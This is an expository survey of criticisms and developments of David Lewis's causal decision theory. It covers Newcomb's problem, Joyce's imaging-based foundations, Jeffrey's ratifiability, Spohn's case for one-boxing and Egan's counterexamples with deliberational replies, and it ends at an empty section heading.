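# Criticisms and developments of David Lewis's causal decision theory since 1981

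## Lewis's theory and the foundations Joyce gave it

Causal decision theory (CDT) and its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), both hold that one should choose the act with the highest expected utility, but they disagree about which credences to use in calculating it. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and a utility is a number representing how much the agent wants an outcome. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by a credence. EDT uses credences conditional on the act, while CDT uses causal expected utility, which counts only what the act may bring about.

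EDT and CDT agree about most everyday choices, because an act that is a sign of good results is usually also their cause. In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published a puzzle on which they disagree, which he got from the physicist William Newcomb. Several philosophers responded with causal theories, including David Lewis of Princeton, who published his in 1981. EDT still had one clear advantage, a rigorous mathematical foundation. James Joyce set out to give CDT an equally good one in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999).

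### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing. She knows all of this.

| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
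| --- | --- | --- |
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice people make, and that the agent's utility rises in step with her dollars. EDT, in the form that Richard Jeffrey gave it, values an act A by

V(A) = Σ_S P(S | A) · u(A & S)

where the states S form a partition, a set of propositions of which exactly one is true, and P(S | A) is the agent's credence in S conditional on her doing A. Joyce calls V(A) the "news value" of the act, since it measures how welcome the news would be that she was going to do it. The sums are:

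- One box: 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000
- Two boxes: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

A causal theorist objects that the choice cannot affect what is in the box. She therefore evaluates both options using the agent's present credence m that the million is there. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000m. Two-boxing is worth 1,001,000m + 1,000(1 − m), or 1,000,000m + 1,000, which is $1,000 more for any value of m.

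One-boxers end up richer on average, a fact evidentialists emphasize. The most persuasive argument for two-boxing is probably one that the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* traces to Nozick. Imagine a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. Whether the box is empty or holds the million, the friend will advise taking both boxes, because the agent gets an extra $1,000 either way. The agent knows what this better-informed friend would advise, so it is hard to see why she should wait to hear it or do the opposite.

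The structure does not need a predictor. Joyce opens his book by asking the reader to believe that half the people interested in decision theory carry a gene for foolish choices, and that all and only the carriers read on to page 3. Turning the page would then be terrible news, but it would not give anyone the gene, so a reader who stopped at page 2 would give up an enjoyable book for nothing. Lewis, in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981, reprinted 1988), thought EDT was simple and elegant but wrong in such cases, where following it amounts to "an irrational policy of managing the news".

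### Lewis's formula

Lewis put the causal information into the states. His formula is

U(A) = Σ_K P(K) · V(A & K)

where each K is a dependency hypothesis, his term for a maximally specific proposition about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her present acts. P(K) is her unconditional credence in K, and V(A & K) is the value she sets on doing A if K is true. Within each K Lewis calculates value just as an evidentialist would, by averaging over possible worlds with conditional credences. The causal part of the theory lies entirely in the choice of the K's and in the use of unconditional credences for them.

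A dependency hypothesis specifies how outcomes depend on what an agent does. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who assigns utility 5 to passing an exam without study, 1 to passing after study, −2 to failing without study and −8 to failing after study. If she takes "I will pass" and "I will fail" as her states, not studying is better in both, so she decides not to study. This reasoning mistakenly treats passing as fixed when it depends on what she does. One dependency hypothesis is that she would have a 90% chance of passing if she studied and a 20% chance if she did not. If she is sure of that hypothesis, she should study, because the expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

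Only two dependency hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem. If the opaque box contains the million, taking only that box would bring $1,000,000 and taking both would bring $1,001,000. If it is empty, taking only that box would bring nothing and taking both would bring $1,000. Giving these hypotheses credences m and 1 − m yields the causal sums above.

Lewis thought that he and the other causalists shared one idea and differed mainly in emphasis and formulation. Robert Stalnaker proposed the earliest version in a 1972 letter to Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in 1978. It weights each outcome by the agent's credence in the conditional "if I were to do A, this outcome would result". In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow shows that this can fail when there is no fact about which outcome would result. Suppose someone offers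 to sell you, for $100, a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads, so that you would lose either $99 or $100. If there is no fact about which way the coin would land if you took the bet, then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false and get credence zero. The weighted sum is then zero, and the bet looks no worse than declining it. Lewis avoids this by allowing conditionals about chances, such as "if I took the bet, each loss would have a chance of one half". Brian Skyrms built his K's from the factors outside the agent's influence and tried to do without unanalysed conditionals, but Gallow proves that Skyrms's sums match Lewis's under fairly mild assumptions.

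Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that a theory based on such conditionals is different from, and better than, causal decision theory. Gallow replies that the founders of CDT were using these conditionals all along, and on the textual evidence he seems to be right.

### The trouble with partitions

Lewis's formula needs the right states. Suppose someone describes Newcomb's problem differently:

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
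| --- | --- | --- |
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

These states look acceptable, since each one together with an act fixes how much money the agent gets. Her unconditional credences in them are 0.9 and 0.1. One-boxing is then worth 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000. These are exactly the values that evidential decision theory gives, although the calculation used no conditional credences.

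Lewis can explain the error. "The prediction is right" is not a dependency hypothesis, because whether it is true depends causally on what the agent does. If the million is there, taking one box makes the prediction right and taking both makes it wrong. Lewis's formula therefore does not apply to it. A cruder description of the states fails in the same way, since if the only "state" is one that is bound to obtain, the formula reduces to V(A), the evidential value.

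Jeffrey's equation does not have this weakness. It gives the same V(A) on any partition, however coarse, provided that one values each act-and-state pair by the same rule. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, calls this property partition invariance and thinks no theory of choice can do without it. People make decisions using rough categories such as "it rains" or "she gets the job", not maximally specific causal hypotheses, so a formula that is reliable only for a complete causal description is of little use to them. Lewis accepted this restriction. It does not prove his theory false, since causal reasoning may require a privileged partition, but it does make the formula an incomplete guide to ordinary choices.

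### Imaging

Joyce's solution was to change how the agent supposes that she does an act. He replaced the conditional credence used in EDT with imaging, an operation that Lewis had described in 1976. Imaging moves the agent's credence in each world where she does not do the act to the nearest worlds where she does.

John Collins (1996), in *Supposition and Choice*, illustrates the difference between conditionalising and imaging with a picture adapted from Bas van Fraassen. Possible worlds are points on a table top, and credence is mud spread over the table, thicker where the agent thinks the truth is more likely to lie. Conditionalising on A removes all the mud outside the region where A is true and leaves the rest in the same proportions. Imaging on A removes no mud, but moves the mud at each point outside the region to the nearest point inside it.

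Four worlds matter in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent leans towards two-boxing, with credence 0.3 that she will take one box, and the predictor is 90% reliable. The second column gives her credence in each world.

| World | Credence | Conditional on one-boxing | Imaged on one-boxing | Imaged on two-boxing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One box, million there | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0 |
| One box, empty | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0 |
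| Two boxes, million there | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Two boxes, empty | 0.63 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |

Imaging on one-boxing moves the credence in each two-boxing world to the nearest world where the agent takes only one box. That world has the same box contents, so the 0.07 for taking both boxes with the million there moves to the first row, making 0.34, and the 0.63 moves from the last row to the second. Imaging on two-boxing moves credence the other way. In both imaged columns the million has credence 0.34, the same as the agent gave it to begin with (0.27 + 0.07). Conditionalising on one-boxing raises it to 0.90.

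If P_A is the credence function that results from imaging on A, causal expected utility becomes

U(A) = Σ_w P_A(w) · u(w)

with a sum over worlds w. One-boxing is worth 340,000 and two-boxing 341,000. To work with coarser events E, Joyce splits the sum:

U(A) = Σ_E P_A(E) · U(A & E), where U(A & E) = Σ_w P_A(w | E) · u(w)

The second equation gives the value of an act-and-event pair as an average over worlds weighted by the imaged credences, whereas Lewis used the original credences. Joyce argues that only weighting by the imaged credences makes the total independent of the partition.

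The troublesome states now give the same totals as the sums over worlds. When credences are imaged on one-boxing, "the prediction is right" has credence 0.34, and the act is worth 0.34 × 1,000,000 = 340,000. When they are imaged on two-boxing, the same state has credence 0.66, and the act is worth 0.66 × 1,000 + 0.34 × 1,001,000 = 341,000.

The figure of 0.34 depends on how likely the agent thinks she is to take one box, so it changes as she makes up her mind. This is harmless in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing always stays $1,000 ahead. In other problems, the ranking of the acts can change too. Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, answers that the agent should calculate only from credences that reflect all her evidence about what her acts would cause.

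### One theorem for two theories

A representation theorem starts from an agent's preferences, with no numbers attached. It shows that if her preferences obey certain axioms, as they should, then there is a credence function and a utility function on which she always prefers whatever has the higher expected utility. One such axiom is that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. The agent need not calculate expected utilities, but she behaves as if she did, and this gives "expected utility" a definite meaning in terms of her attitudes. Joyce thinks nobody should take a decision theory seriously until it has such a theorem.

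EDT had an excellent foundation in a theorem that Ethan Bolker proved in the 1960s. Brad Armendt had offered a foundation for CDT in 1986, but Joyce found none of the existing results fully acceptable. He also chose not to build on Leonard Savage's classic 1954 theorem, which requires the agent to have preferences about acts that lead to an equally desirable outcome in every circumstance. For many outcomes, no remotely plausible act does this.

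Joyce's own theorem is about supposition in general. Write P(X ‖ A) for the agent's credence in X on the supposition that she does A, and leave open what kind of supposition it is. He asks three things of it. P(· ‖ A) must obey the laws of probability, it must give A itself probability 1, and it must never give X less than the agent's original credence in A and X together. Conditionalising meets these conditions and so does imaging, as the table confirms: the first row starts at 0.27 and rises under either method of supposing one-boxing. The value of X on the supposition of A is then

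V(X ‖ A) = Σ_w [P(w & X ‖ A) / P(X ‖ A)] · u(w)

and a rational agent chooses an act A for which V(A ‖ A) is at least as great as V(B ‖ B) for every alternative B. If the supposition is conditionalising, this is EDT. If it is imaging, it is CDT.

Joyce's theorem generalises Bolker's to preferences under a supposition. It makes assumptions about how the agent ranks propositions by preference and how she ranks them by confidence. Joyce needs the confidence ranking because, as Bolker proved, preferences alone do not settle credences in Jeffrey's framework. For example, an agent who thinks a good outcome and a bad one equally likely, and values them at +1 and −1, has exactly the same preferences by Bolker's equations as someone who gives the good outcome credence 0.75 and the bad one 0.25, and values them at +1 and −3.

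Joyce therefore adds axioms for confidence, such as transitivity, and conditions that link the rankings to each other. For example, suppose X and Y have value 0, and Z, which excludes both, has value 10 and credence 0.2. If X has credence 0.3 and Y has 0.1, then "X or Z" has value 2/0.5 = 4, while "Y or Z" has value 2/0.3, about 6.7. X lowers the value more because it is likelier than Y. So Joyce requires an agent who prefers "Y or Z" to "X or Z" in such a case to be more confident of X than of Y. With such conditions, the credence function is unique.

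This is a real gain, but to get it Joyce gives up the hope, shared by Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Savage, of deriving the laws of probability from rational preference. He treats those laws as a separate requirement on belief. In defense, he points out that a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire can still think some events unlikely. That seems right about belief, but someone who doubts that credences must obey the probability laws will find no independent argument for that claim here. The axioms are also very demanding, since they require the agent to compare every pair of propositions. Joyce reads them as requiring only that her actual opinions could be extended to cover every pair.

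Because the theorem covers any supposition that meets the conditions, it supports both theories equally well, and Joyce accepts that formal grounds no longer favour either. His case for CDT therefore rests mainly on Newcomb problems, where he reports a broad though not universal consensus for the causal answer. More recent work includes general arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* cites Andrew Bacon's (2022) proof that only followers of CDT maximise the expectation of actual value, and Michael Nielsen's (2024) proof that CDT alone respects the value of information. In Newcomb's problem, for example, an evidentialist would pay to keep the opaque box shut, because she knows she would take both boxes whatever she saw inside. Bacon's proof will not persuade an evidentialist who denies that expected actual value, in his sense, should guide action.

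### Which worlds are nearest

Everything causal in Joyce's version of CDT depends on the nearness of worlds, so a different measure of nearness can turn it back into EDT. Suppose that the nearest world to one where the agent takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty is a world where she takes one box and the predictor, still right, has put the million in. Imaging on one-boxing then moves the 0.63 to the first row of the table and the 0.07 to the second, for totals of 0.90 and 0.10. One-boxing is again worth 900,000, and two-boxing is worth 101,000 on the same measure.

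A causalist has to rule that measure out, and Lewis could do so with his account of similarity. He explains in *Philosophical Papers Volume II* (1986) that the similarity that matters consists in matching particular facts and conforming to the laws of nature. A world with the same past up to the moment of choice, and so the same contents in the box, matches the actual world better than one in which yesterday went differently. If the laws are deterministic, keeping the past fixed requires a small breach of them.

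Joyce commits himself to less. He reads P_A(X) as the agent's view of how likely X would be if she did A. On Gallow's account, he requires only that it be at least the objective chance she expects X would have, and at most one minus the chance she expects not-X would have. If she is sure that a coin she tossed would have a 0.5 chance of heads, both limits are 0.5. If she instead has credence 0.8 that the chance would be 0.5 and credence 0.2 that there is no fact about it, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the theory does not determine a value between them.

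He also doubts that anyone can explain such causal beliefs in non-causal terms. In his 2000 paper he states this without argument, and notes that Jeffrey believed the opposite and made several serious attempts to recover the causal answer from ordinary conditional credences.

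## Separating the decision from the act: Jeffrey and Spohn

Jeffrey's best-known attempt to get the causal answer from ordinary conditional credences came in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). According to the encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, he was responding to challenges from causal theorists. He distinguished deciding on an act from performing it, since someone can decide to take only the opaque box and then, through some lapse, take both. Wolfgang Spohn (2012) used the same distinction in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* to argue that causal theorists should take one box.

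### Ratifiable decisions

An option is ratifiable if it still looks best on the supposition that one has decided on it. Jeffrey advised agents to choose ratifiable options. If dA is a final decision to do A, his condition is that, for every alternative B,

V(A | dA) ≥ V(B | dA), where V(B | dA) = Σ_S P(S | B & dA) · u(B & S)

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem forecasts decisions with 90% reliability. If the agent has finally decided on one box, her credence that the million is there is 0.9. Taking one box is then worth 900,000, and taking both is worth 0.9 × 1,001,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 901,000. If she has decided on both, her credence in the million is 0.1, so taking one box is worth 100,000 and taking both is worth 101,000.

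| | Takes one box | Takes both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has decided on one box | 900,000 | 901,000 |
| Has decided on both | 100,000 | 101,000 |

One-boxing is not ratifiable, because an agent who had decided on it would do better to take both boxes. Two-boxing is ratifiable, so Jeffrey's agent takes both, although her calculation uses only conditional credences.

These sums give the million the same credence whichever act follows the decision. The decision therefore "screens off" the act from the prediction, meaning that once she knows her decision, her act gives her no further evidence about what is in the box. That is reasonable if the predictor relies on her character and cannot foresee her departing from her decision. If the predictor is instead 90% reliable about what she actually takes, whatever she decided, then on either decision taking one box is worth 900,000 and taking both is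 worth 101,000, so one-boxing is ratifiable and two-boxing is not. CDT still recommends taking both boxes, since their contents are already fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that by 2004 Jeffrey had conceded that ratification does not make EDT agree with CDT in every case.

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, found another kind of disagreement between EDT and CDT, which remains even if both consider only ratifiable options. A "nice demon" has predicted whether the agent will do Act 1 or Act 2, and she is certain that its prediction is right. If her act matches the prediction, she gets 1 for Act 1 or 2 for Act 2. Otherwise she gets nothing. At first she is 90% confident that the demon predicted Act 1. Both acts are ratifiable, because once she decides on either one, she will be sure the demon predicted it. EDT values the acts at 1 and 2 and recommends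 Act 2. CDT values them at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and recommends Act 1. Further deliberation does not remove the disagreement, because an agent who settles on Act 1 becomes sure the demon predicted it, and the causal utilities become 1 for Act 1 and 0 for Act 2. Act 2 is arguably the better choice, so the example does little to support CDT.

Joyce argued in 2007 that the motive for ratification is itself causal, and he seems to be right. For someone who values acts as news, learning that she had decided on one box and taken it would be worth $900,000, far more than the $101,000 for deciding on both and taking them. She seems to have no reason to care that, having decided on one box, she would find taking both $1,000 better, unless she wants to know what taking the second box would add. Skyrms's formal definition also supports Joyce's argument, because it requires separating the agent's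 acts from states outside her influence, which takes causal judgment.

### Knowing one's own mind

Jeffrey's rule revises EDT. Other philosophers held that an ideal agent who applies EDT properly already gets the causal answer. Sobel's *Metatickles and Ratificationism* distinguishes this position from revisions like Jeffrey's. The leading argument for it, now known as the tickle defence, came from Ellery Eells in the early 1980s.

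An example about smoking shows how it works. In the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to take seriously the hypothesis that a gene makes its carriers more likely both to smoke and to develop cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Jeffrey's later chapter *Decision* supplies figures. A smoker has credence 0.3 that she carries the gene. Carriers have a 90% chance of continuing to smoke and a 20% chance of cancer, while non-carriers have a 50% chance of continuing and a 1% chance of cancer. Her credence in cancer is then about 0.093 if she continues and 0.025 if she quits. Let smoking be worth 5 and cancer −100. EDT values continuing at 5 − 9.3 = −4.3 and quitting at −2.5, so it recommends quitting, although quitting would not improve her health.

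If she knew she was a carrier, continuing would be worth −15 and quitting −20. If she knew she was not, the values would be 4 and −1. Continuing is better by 5 either way.

Eells argues that the smoker need not know anything about her genes. The gene can influence her choice only through her beliefs and desires, which she can discover by introspection. Once she has noticed her craving (the "tickle"), lighting a cigarette gives her no further evidence about the gene. Her credence that she will get cancer is then the same whether she continues or quits, so EDT recommends continuing. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, if knowing her own beliefs and desires leaves the agent with the same credence in the million whether she takes one box or both, EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both.

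Lewis objected that some people do not know their own desires, or do not act on them, and that a theory of rational choice should advise them too. Paul Horwich added that an agent might know her beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce her choice, so the choice could still be news to her. Eells answered with a version of the defence in which she learns about herself as she deliberates. Huttegger developed this approach in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, but the two theories can still diverge if the predictor knows more than the agent does about how she decides. This is a serious exception because such a predictor is easy to imagine. Sobel thought that even where the defence succeeds, it gives the right recommendation for the wrong reasons.

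Jeffrey eventually tried to dismiss Newcomb problems altogether. In *Decision* he argues that they "seem ill posed as decision problems" because they give the agent too much information. Suppose she is told that the million is there with probability 0.9 if she takes one box and 0.1 if she takes both, and that, if the million is there, the probability that she will take one box is 0.9. These three figures fix her credence that she will take one box at 0.5, so it cannot change as she makes up her mind. Jeffrey similarly argues that the smoker who accepts Fisher's hypothesis is not really making up her mind but "trying to discover how it is already made up".

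This argument needs the probability of each choice given what is in the box, but the usual story gives only the predictor's reliability for each choice. If an agent has credence 0.3 that she will one-box, her probability of one-boxing given that the million is there is about 0.79. This figure can change as she deliberates, even though the predictor's reliability stays the same.

### Spohn's case for one-boxing

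Jeffrey used decisions to evaluate acts. Brian Hedden objected in 2012 that a decision can have its own consequences, and that one should compare it with rival decisions. Deciding to drive through a flooded stretch of road may be foolish if the water might swamp the car, even if driving through it would be the quickest way home.

Spohn also focuses on what decisions cause. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976. Like other causalists, he had explained one-boxers' wealth by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality, but he came to find that answer "self-pitying".

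His main example is the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. In Spohn's version, a scientist offers someone $10,000 if, by midnight, she has formed the intention to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours and have no later effects. A brain scanner checks her intention, and the money depends only on its reading. By noon the reading will be settled, and she will have no incentive to drink. If she foresees this, it seems she cannot form the intention.

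Spohn thinks she can. Her decision before midnight has two effects, the scanner's reading and her drinking the next day:

reading ← decision → drinking

Deciding to drink brings her $10,000 and a few bad hours, so it is the better decision on purely causal grounds. At noon she simply carries it out. Spohn draws the same graph for Newcomb's problem:

prediction ← decision → act

Eells had also included the decision in his account, but he supposed that a further cause influenced both the decision and the prediction. In Spohn's graph, the decision itself influences the prediction. The agent should therefore decide to take one box, because this raises the chance of getting the million.

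Spohn calls a graph that includes the agent's decision "reflexive". To recover an ordinary decision problem from it, he removes the decision. The prediction and the act remain correlated, so the smaller graph needs an arrow between them. This arrow would normally run from the earlier event, the prediction, to the later one, the act. But causal modellers delete arrows leading into an act, because a deliberating agent treats her act as something she sets herself. The correlation would then disappear, and two-boxing would be the better choice.

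Spohn instead draws the arrow from the act to the prediction. He calls it a "shadow arrow". It reflects the missing common cause and does not mean that the act affects the past. With it, both options get the values that EDT gives them, so one-boxing has the higher value.

Spohn defends this reversal, the crucial step, by considering an effect of the decision that comes after the act. Under the usual rule, there would be an arrow from the act to that effect, and nothing would delete it. He argues that earlier effects should be treated the same way, because timing makes no difference to the causal structure. A two-boxer can agree that the two effects should be treated alike but remove both arrows, because changing the act while keeping the decision fixed would alter neither effect.

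The argument therefore depends on whether the agent can act against her decision. In the earlier table, an agent who decides on one box but takes both can expect $901,000, the highest figure. Jeffrey counted that extra $1,000 against one-boxing. Spohn denies that she can plan to get it. Being decided, in his sense, includes refusing to reconsider, so someone who expects to decide again has not yet decided. The agent's real alternatives are to decide on one box and take it, for $900,000, or to decide on both and take them, for $101,000.

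Spohn insists that this is still causal decision theory, and he explains why with three cases about smoking. If smoking causes cancer, one should not smoke. If a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, as Fisher suggested, someone with the desire should smoke. But if the desire itself causes cancer, independently of smoking, a rational person would not have the desire and so would not smoke. Spohn gives weight to a correlation between an act and an outcome only when the agent's own decision or desire causes both. He ignores the correlation that the gene produces, as any causalist would.

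The story of the harmful desire is less convincing than he suggests. Someone who has the desire already faces the risk, and going without the cigarette will not reduce it.

### Whether the agent was already committed

In the usual telling of Newcomb's problem, the agent learns about the boxes only after the predictor has acted. A decision she makes at that point cannot affect the prediction, so Spohn's graph seems not to apply. Spohn replies that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along, and that deliberation reveals the commitment to her. He points out that people have many beliefs they have never considered, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa, and that they often find on reflection that they had already decided something. He suggests that the predictor observes the agent's consistent rationality and infers what she will do. He admits that this "may be the weak part"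 of his account.

Spohn's reply does look weak. He says the agent is committed to one-boxing simply by being rational, but whether rationality requires one-boxing is the question in dispute. If two-boxers are right, a rational agent was committed to taking both boxes. The reply also doesn't help someone who had no commitment before she saw the boxes, since she cannot acquire one in time to influence the prediction.

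Two-boxers can accept much of what Spohn says about early decisions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they can agree that an agent who expects to face the problem should cultivate a disposition to one-box. Before the prediction, that disposition is worth $900,000, while a disposition to take both boxes is worth $101,000. But they deny that this makes the later act of one-boxing rational. After the prediction, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more, whether or not she prepared. Spohn must say that a rational decision can settle the later act too, leaving nothing further to evaluate.

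The toxin puzzle poses no timing problem for Spohn, because the scientist explicitly asks for an early decision. But at noon the agent still has a glass in front of her and no reason to drink it. Spohn says he does not know the general rule for choosing when several decisions follow one another, but thinks he does not need it here because the puzzle contains only one decision. Anyone who thinks the agent faces a new choice at noon will disagree, since on that view the puzzle contains two decisions.

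### Credences about one's own acts

Joyce's version of CDT lets a deliberating agent have credences about what she will do, as in the calculation with imaging. Spohn had argued in 1977 that a decision model should contain no such credences. In *The Core of Free Will* (2007), he explains that someone asking what to do considers her aims and the likely consequences of her options, but not how likely she is to choose each one. Isaac Levi defended a similar view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

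One argument for their view concerns betting. The price a person will pay for a bet normally indicates her credence. Suppose someone offers the agent in Newcomb's problem a free bet that pays $5,000 if she takes only the opaque box. One-boxing is now better than two-boxing by $4,000, whatever the box contains, so she takes one box. The bet has given her a new reason to one-box, but it hasn't measured any credence. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, show that this happens with any such bet if one defines credence, as Ramsey did, through choices among gambles. Joyce replies that this problem makes credences about one's own acts hard to measure, but not incoherent.

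The ban alone would not refute EDT. The usual definition of P(S | A) divides by P(A), the agent's credence that she will do A, but one can follow Ramsey in treating conditional credences as basic. Spohn softened his earlier position in his 2012 paper. His reflexive graphs allow credences about acts, although he removes these credences when he reduces the graph to an ordinary decision problem.

Joyce thinks that such credences are part of seeing oneself as free. If an agent is sure that deciding on an act will make her do it, her confidence that she will decide on it can be self-fulfilling, and becoming more confident gives her evidence that she was right to do so. He concludes that she may set aside prior evidence about what she is likely to do, a claim he calls the evidential autonomy thesis. He can therefore reply to Jeffrey that statistics about how people choose need not fix her credence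 about her own choice. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* objects that Joyce relies on a flawed notion of justification, and that his account would extend the same freedom to beliefs people form in response to evidence.

Liu and Price regard much of the dispute as verbal. Joyce calls a strengthening intention a kind of belief, whereas Ramsey and Levi reserve that word for states that are responsive to evidence. Both sides agree that an agent does not decide what to do by predicting it. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) illustrates the difference between predicting and deciding with a person whose brain contains a chip that lets scientists control her behavior. They tell her they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, so she predicts that she will go. She bases this prediction on what they told her, not on any reason to walk.

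Even if the disagreement is partly about words, a ban on these credences would rule out a use Joyce (2009) makes of them. In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, he points out that what an agent is likely to do can be evidence about what her acts would cause, and his theory requires her to take that evidence into account.

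## Egan's counterexamples and the replies from deliberation

In some decision problems, unlike Newcomb's, the better act changes as the agent makes up her mind. Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed the best-known example, Death in Damascus, in their 1978 defence of CDT. An agent must travel to Aleppo or Damascus. Death has predicted which city she will choose and is waiting there. If he is right, she will die.

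Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020), gives a version with numbers. Living is worth 10 and dying 0. If she goes to Damascus, the probability that Death is there is 0.9. If she goes to Aleppo, the probability that he is there is only 0.6. Let a be her credence that she will go to Aleppo. Her credence that Death is in Aleppo is then 0.6a + 0.1(1 − a), which gives

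U(Aleppo) = 9 − 5a

U(Damascus) = 1 + 5a

When she is sure she will go to Damascus, Aleppo is worth 9 and Damascus 1. If she therefore switches and becomes sure she will go to Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 4 and Damascus 6. This is decision instability, in which settling on any option gives evidence that another would be better. It is only a small problem for CDT if Death predicts both choices equally well, because neither city is then clearly the right one. Andy Egan looked for cases where one option seems clearly wrong.

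### The Psychopath Button

In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2005, published in 2007), Egan describes a man who can push a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live with them than die. He is confident that he is not a psychopath and that only a psychopath would push the button. Given his present credences, CDT recommends pushing. Egan thinks this is irrational, and he reports that nearly everyone agrees.

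Egan traces the mistake to Lewis's use of unconditional credences in dependency hypotheses, which holds fixed the agent's initial views about what causes what while she compares her options. That works for the smoker who may carry a cancer gene, because the gene would cause cancer whether or not she smokes. In the Button case, however, being a psychopath makes pushing fatal. Evidence that the agent is a psychopath is therefore evidence that pushing would be fatal, and CDT ignores it.

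Egan adds a case about an infallible oracle who predicts that you will be bitten by a rabid dog. The sensible response is to get vaccinated and wear thick clothes. But you may be confident that if you poisoned the neighbors' dogs, you would escape the bite. CDT counts that confidence in favor of poisoning them, even though you know that if you do poison them, you will be bitten anyway.

EDT gives the answers Egan wants in these cases, but he rejects it because it tells the smoker to give up a harmless pleasure. He also rejects a compromise, which the blog post *Problems for Decision Theories* (2008) describes. It tells people to choose a ratifiable option, one that still looks best on the supposition that they have decided on it, and to follow EDT if there isn't one. Egan's objection uses an example from Anil Gupta, to which one can give illustrative numbers:

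| | Has the condition typical of cigar smokers | Has the condition typical of cigarette smokers | Has neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smoke a cigar | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Smoke a cigarette | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Smoke nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If people's final choices reliably reveal their condition, someone who decides on a cigar would do better with a cigarette, and someone who decides on a cigarette would do better with a cigar, so not smoking is the only ratifiable option. But an agent who is 95% confident that she will smoke, and thinks cigars and cigarettes equally likely, values not smoking at 0.5 and either kind of smoking at about 9.5, so it seems absurd to tell her not to smoke.

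The post's author replies that anyone the rule persuades not to smoke thereby gets strong evidence that she has neither condition. Egan answered that a decision theory should also judge other people's choices, and that it would be bizarre to tell a cigar smoker she ought to have smoked nothing when that would probably have harmed her. This answer seems right, and Egan admits that it leaves him without a theory of his own.

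### Deliberating to an equilibrium

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, assigns numbers to the Psychopath Button case. Pushing is worth −100 to a psychopath and 10 to anyone else, and not pushing is worth 0. The agent's credence that she is a psychopath is 0.01 at first, but 0.9 conditional on pushing and 0 conditional on not pushing. Pushing therefore has an initial expected utility of 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9. Once she has decided to push, its expected utility is 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89.

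Between these extremes, the value of pushing depends on her credence x that she will push. Her credence that she is a psychopath is 0.9x, so pushing is worth 10 − 99x.

| Credence in pushing | Credence in being a psychopath | Value of pushing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/90 (about 0.011) | 0.01 | 8.9 |
| 10/99 (about 0.101) | 1/11 (about 0.091) | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | −39.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | −89 |

Arntzenius gives −80 as the last value of pushing, and 10/110 and 9/110 as the credences at which the acts are equally good, but these figures do not follow from his inputs.

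The second row is a deliberational equilibrium, a state of credences about her own acts that further calculation of expected utilities gives her no reason to change. Brian Skyrms's *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990) models how an agent could reach it:

1. She calculates the causal expected utility of each act from her current credences.
2. She averages these utilities, weighting each by her credence that she will do the act. Skyrms calls the result the status quo.
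3. She becomes more confident that she will do the acts whose utility is above the status quo, and less confident that she will do those below it.
4. She adjusts her other credences to match. In the Button, the natural way is to keep her credence in being a psychopath, given each act, where it was.
5. She starts again with the new credences, and stops when they no longer change.

One rule for the third step multiplies her credence in each act by that act's utility and divides by the value of the status quo. The rule uses a scale where the worst outcome is worth 0, obtained here by adding 100 to every utility. Pushing is then initially worth 108.9, not pushing 100, and the status quo about 100.1. After one round, her credence in pushing rises from 0.0111 to 0.0121, and the value of pushing on the original scale drops from 8.9 to 8.8. A starting credence of 0.5 would instead fall to about 0.38.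 With repeated rounds, her credence approaches 10/99 from either starting point.

All this requires her to have credences about her own acts, which Spohn (in 1977) and Levi wanted to ban.

### Arntzenius and Joyce on regret

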